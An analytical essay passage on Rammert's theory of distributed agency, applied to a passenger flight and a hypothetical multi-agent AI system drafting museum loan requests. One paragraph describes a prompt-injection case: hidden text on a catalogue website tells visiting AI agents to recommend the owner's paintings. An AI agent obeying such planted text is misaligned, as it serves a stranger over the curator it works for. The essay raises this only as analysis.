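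Rammert had partly anticipated the objection in 2008, when he rejected a "substantial definition" of action and proposed to study "observable practices" instead. This is a good answer for intentionality, which he ties to the vocabulary in use, because he and Krummheuer would then look at the same evidence. It does not work for contingency, because whether Max can act otherwise does not depend on what Dave and Sonja believe. An analyst has to settle that by examining the program or watching it under varied conditions.

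Relying on the analyst's judgement is not a defect here, and Krummheuer does it too. Her method prioritises the human participants' interpretation of the situation, so she also decides beforehand whose perspective counts. Comparing her first two recordings also shows something that neither visitor could have told her. Sonja treated Max as unable to help with the difficult word, but her audience only repeated the word, and Dave's exchange shows that Max could have done the same.

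## What the distinction shows: a passenger flight and human–AI systems

Krummheuer's visitors each dealt with a single machine. Rammert is more interested in actions to which many people, machines and programs contribute, and his main example in 2008 is an Airbus taking some two hundred tourists to Tenerife. He asks who or what is acting when they fly there, and his answer is "distributed agency", the view that many human and technical units carry out one action.

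### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert lists the candidates in three columns, with a question mark after each. The people include the pilot, the co-pilot, the radio operator and the flight controller, followed by the tourist office, the airline and the whole aviation industry. The machines range from the jet engine and the rudder to the booking machine, and the programs from the autopilot to the reservation software.

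He expects a social scientist to name the pilot as the actor, because the pilot knows the destination, can intervene and bears responsibility for the flight. But accidents have shown that a flight can depend on what the pilot and co-pilot, or the pilot and a controller, tell each other. The actor may therefore be a team, or a group of people spread across the aircraft and several control centres. The airline could also count as the actor, since it planned the route and the departure time. The crew then look like agents carrying out a principal's orders.

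Rammert thinks an engineer's reply that nobody flies without engines and lift would add little, because engines and wings contribute only at the level of causality. The autopilot matters more. Its many programs continually measure, compute and correct the height, speed and direction, and it steers for most of the flight. The automatic landing system sometimes even prevents the pilot from intervening. Writing about military aircraft in 2002, Rammert had already observed that what an aircraft can do now depends more on its electronics than on the construction of its airframe.

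He uses "intra-activity" for the way the machines and programs work together, but he does not sort the flight's other relations by name. His definitions give this result:

| Parties | Relation | What happens between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot and co-pilot; pilot and controller | Interaction | They agree on a new height or warn each other |
| Pilot and autopilot; co-pilot and navigation computer | Interactivity | The person enters a course, responds to an alarm or takes over the steering |
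| Autopilot, sensors and navigation programs | Intra-activity | They exchange measurements and correct the course |

A controller who reads a radar screen and then speaks to the pilot moves from interactivity to interaction within seconds. The conversation is still interaction when it takes place over the radio, because both parties are people. The airline is harder to place, because a company is not a person. A manager's phone call to the pilot about a change of shift is interaction, while a new roster sent out by a scheduling program is interactivity.

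The distinction is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose that ice blocks one of the sensors that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agree, and the autopilot switches itself off. So far, the problem is one of intra-activity. An alarm then returns the steering to a pilot who has had little to do for two hours and does not know what has happened, which is a problem of interactivity. If the pilot pulls the nose up while the co-pilot, who also thinks he is steering, pushes it down, their interaction has failed as well. Investigators would have to follow the accident through all three relations to explain it, because they would find only human error if they looked just at the crew, or only a technical fault if they looked just at the sensors.

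### The hybrid constellation as the unit of action

Rammert concludes that the hybrid constellation as a whole is the unit of action that flies the tourists to Tenerife, not the pilot, the airline or the aircraft. To describe such a constellation, a researcher has to find out how the contributions are distributed and connected, and what level of agency each member has in the situation. Rammert compares the constellation to a collective actor such as a company, except that its members are not all human.

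People nevertheless say that the pilot flew the plane. Rammert explains this habit with the example of Descartes, whom we credit with the thought "I think, therefore I am". Descartes had read and argued with other thinkers. Dozens of printers then reproduced his sentence, and hundreds of professors taught it. By tradition, we leave out what came before and after and credit the whole achievement to one author. Rammert calls this an efficient way to teach because it reduces complexity, but he wants researchers to put back what it leaves out.

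Rammert gives no rule for deciding who and what belongs to the constellation. In 2003 he counted the crew's training, the maintenance of the aircraft and earlier decisions about air routes as parts of the same action. By that standard, the pilot's mathematics teacher would also belong. Yet his 2008 list leaves out the passengers, although he says that the flight needs more than two hundred paying passengers. The most workable rule is to include whatever is needed to answer the question being asked. The crew, the controller and the autopilot may be enough to explain why the plane turned left over the sea, but an explanation of why it flew on a Saturday has to include the airline and the tourist office.

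Distribution also occurs without modern technology. In the 2003 paper Rammert took up Martin Heidegger's example of hammering and found that even this simple act depends on many things, including the carpenter's plan, the hammer, the nail, the wall, the customs of the trade and the master who taught the carpenter. Five years later he recommended the concept of distributed agency only for advanced technologies and established hybrid constellations. This restriction fits his view that talk of agency adds nothing in the case of a hammer, but it means that whether the concept applies depends mostly on the levels of agency. The flight differs from hammering more because some of its technical units can select what to do than because many units take part.

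### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

Two constellations with the same members can work differently. In a hierarchy, as Rammert describes it, designers divide a task among specialised parts, couple them tightly and link them in a fixed sequence under general rules. In framed interactivity, the units work in parallel, are loosely coupled and adapt to the situation within set limits. He takes the contrast from the sociology of organisations. Hierarchy suits mass production, where inputs and surroundings change little, while a research department needs more freedom to change course. Most organisations combine the two.

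Rammert argues that technical parts can be combined well without hierarchy, though engineers long assumed it was the only good way. His main evidence comes from Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer who studied navigation at sea. Hutchins observed a team on an American warship that had to steer into San Diego's narrow harbour entrance after its navigation system failed. One person looked for landmarks, another measured angles and a third drew lines on the chart, while others counted, passed on the data and corrected it. The team settled into a working arrangement step by step, without anybody planning it.

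Rammert infers that such processes need no hierarchical integration. The example doesn't support this, because a warship's crew has ranks, training and a chain of command before anything breaks down, so it shows people improvising inside a hierarchy. That fits the word "framed" rather well, but it makes the two modes look less like alternatives than Rammert suggests.

The name "framed interactivity" is also confusing, because "interactivity" here covers programs that adjust to one another as well as people who deal with programs. This is broader than the relation Rammert calls interactivity. In his 2002 and 2003 papers, he had called a similar mode "fragmental" and interactive distribution, which at least avoided this overlap.

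Both modes can occur in a flight. An automatic landing system that locks out the pilot works as a hierarchy, with a program briefly in command. Two aircraft that adjusted their distance from each other directly, within limits set by the controllers, would be an example of framed interactivity. Rammert considered this mode rare in 2008 because it departs from the familiar arrangement in which machines carry out people's commands.

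Rammert had suggested in 2002 that a looser arrangement might even be safer. He argued that adding more rigid systems increases the risk of unforeseen breakdowns and makes people less attentive to how humans, machines, programs and surroundings affect one another. This is plausible for the pilot who has had nothing to do for two hours. But he offered no case in which a looser arrangement had prevented an accident, and units that adapt to one another can also surprise the people in charge, for example if the two aircraft both turn to the same side.

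### From air traffic to AI

Rammert's levels of agency and his idea of distributed action have since entered the sociology of AI. In *Technik, Handeln und Praxis. Das Konzept gradualisierten Handelns revisited*, Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert (2019) returned to the graded concept of action they had proposed in 2002. Schrape quotes a later English text in which they defend the highest level, intentionality, by arguing that human intentions are "far less individual than we are inclined to believe", because people rely on shared scripts for what to want and do in a given situation. If such scripts can exist in a culture, the two see no reason why similar ones should not exist in technical form.

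Schrape accepts much of this but thinks it misses actions for which there is no script. For example, John Boyd Dunlop developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian. Bette Nesmith Graham, a secretary and amateur painter, used her experience with paint to invent correction fluid for typing errors. Schrape therefore adds a level for "cognitive transfer", the ability to carry knowledge from one area of experience to another. He also divides contingency into two levels, choosing among given courses of action and generating new ones, so his version has five levels in total.

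He credited generative AI with the ability to produce new courses of action, and chatbots with some capacity for intentional action in limited contexts. He considered AI systems still narrow and dependent on outside control when it came to transfer. He was writing in March 2025 about the systems then available to the public, so his ranking is of little use for judging what later ones can do. He also ranked each system by itself, and a program could rank high on all five levels but still lose vital information when it hands a task to another program.

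Schrape discusses hybrid constellations in which people and technology act together, such as driving a car with assistance systems or making texts or images with AI tools. But he does not use Rammert's three relations, and he calls people's dealings with machines "human-machine interaction". This choice of term matters little for one driver in one car. The three relations become more useful when a person instructs one AI agent and that agent passes parts of the task to other agents.

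### One instruction, several agents

Rammert's definitions extend easily to such a case, though neither he nor Schrape works through one. In a hypothetical example, a museum curator asks an AI agent to find six paintings of harbours that other museums might lend for an exhibition, estimate the transport costs and draft the letters of request. The agent acts as a coordinator and gives the search to a second agent, the costs to a third and the letters to a fourth. The curator sees only her exchange with the coordinator and the finished file, which she passes to the museum's director for signature.

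Her dealings with the coordinator are interactivity, the agents' dealings with one another are intra-activity, and her dealings with the director are interaction. Each can fail in its own way:

- **Interactivity:** The curator asks for museums "nearby", meaning within a day's drive, and the coordinator searches the whole of Europe.
- **Intra-activity:** The search agent finds a note that one painting is too fragile to travel. The coordinator has asked only for titles, owners and dates, so the search agent leaves the note out of its reply.
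- **Interaction:** The curator assumes that the director will check the letters before signing them, and the director assumes that the curator has already done so.

The curator can spot the first failure herself, because the list includes museums in Lisbon and Oslo. She can correct it by rewording her request. The second failure produces a polite, well-written letter asking for a painting that cannot travel, and nothing in the letter reveals the problem. If the owner complains, the curator may well conclude that she phrased the request badly and rewrite it, but that might not help. Asking the coordinator for an explanation would not help much either, since the note never reached it. To find the cause, she would have to see what the agents passed to one another.

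Agents built on language models can write to one another in ordinary sentences, so the curator could read a record of their messages, whereas a pilot could make little of the raw signals between a sensor and an autopilot. But reading every message would take much of the time she had hoped to save by delegating.

The exchanges among the four agents count as intra-activity whether the agents are separate programs or copies of one language model, because the term also covers the active parts of a single system. But the difference affects how far she should trust them. If the museum used another copy of the same model to check the letters, that copy might overlook the same things as the first.

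The boundary between the relations can also shift without the curator's knowledge. The owner of a catalogue website might use hidden text to instruct any visiting AI agent to recommend the owner's paintings. If the curator's search agent complies, it is following a stranger's instruction. By Rammert's definition this is interactivity, but it occurs where the curator would expect only intra-activity.

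The arrangement mixes Rammert's two modes. The coordinator hands out the tasks and the other agents report only to it, as in a hierarchy. But each agent chooses its own steps within its task, as in framed interactivity. The lost note shows a weakness of this combination. The search agent was free enough to discover that the painting was fragile, but it had no direct link to the agent that wrote the letter.

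### Who answers for the outcome

Rammert says little in his papers about who is responsible when a constellation does harm. He gave the 2002 paper as a lecture at a conference called "Technik – System – Verantwortung" ("Technology, System, Responsibility"), but closed by saying that the consequences of distribution for safety, risk, ethics and responsibility were a new topic that he could not treat there. A year later he called it banal that an autopilot has no legal responsibility, which leaves open who does.

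Distributing agency can make it unclear who is to blame. Suppose one of the curator's letters offers a loan fee that the museum cannot afford. The curator blames the AI agent, the company that sells it blames her vague request, and the director blames both. If a hybrid constellation wrote the letter, each can truthfully say that others contributed. The old answer, that the pilot flies the plane, may describe the flight badly, but it makes clear before take-off who is responsible.

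The best reply is that finding out who contributed to an action is a different task from deciding who must answer for it. Patent law illustrates this, in an example that Rammert takes from the social theorist Steve Fuller and uses for another purpose. It lets an inventor profit exclusively from an invention for only a limited time, because generations of earlier work went into it. The law thus treats the achievement as distributed but still names one holder of the patent. Similarly, a court could accept that a dozen people and programs produced the letter and still hold the museum to it.

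A distributed account can also include people whom the simpler one leaves out. Schrape compares a human driver, who reacts to sudden danger by instinct, with a self-driving car, whose developers have to decide its response in advance. Part of the decision has moved to the developers, who had time to think about it. This makes it easier to assign blame, provided that someone looks beyond the car and its passenger.

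The law could also use the differences between these relations. Schrape reports three liability scenarios from the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner that roughly correspond to Rammert's terms. In the first, an AI system assists a person as a "vicarious agent", which resembles interactivity. The phrase suggests that the person or firm using the system answers for its mistakes, as an employer does for an employee's. In the second, people, organisations and machines are so closely intertwined that they form a single network, like a hybrid constellation, and the company at its centre may be liable. In the third, the harm comes from AI systems that work mainly with one another, which Rammert would call intra-activity. Nobody can trace the harm to a single party, so insurance or a fund set up beforehand would pay.

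The objection partly holds in the third scenario. The victim receives money, but nobody in particular has to answer for the harm, and a developer who knows that a fund will pay has less reason to be careful. Rammert's levels of agency do not solve this problem, because a program whose behaviour is highly contingent may still have no money to pay damages and no licence to lose.

The three relations also sort the parties by what they are, not by how much power they have. Schrape points out that AI chatbot providers influence what people do through their choice of training data, terms of use and interface design, and that users are becoming dependent on the largest providers. The curator never meets anyone from the company that runs her agents, but its staff set what Rammert calls the frame when they decided what the agents may do and which of their messages she can read. Rammert expected framed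 interactivity to spread once such frames were "balanced and consented", but he did not say whose consent he meant. The curator agreed to the company's terms with a click, but nobody asked for the consent of the museums that received the letters.
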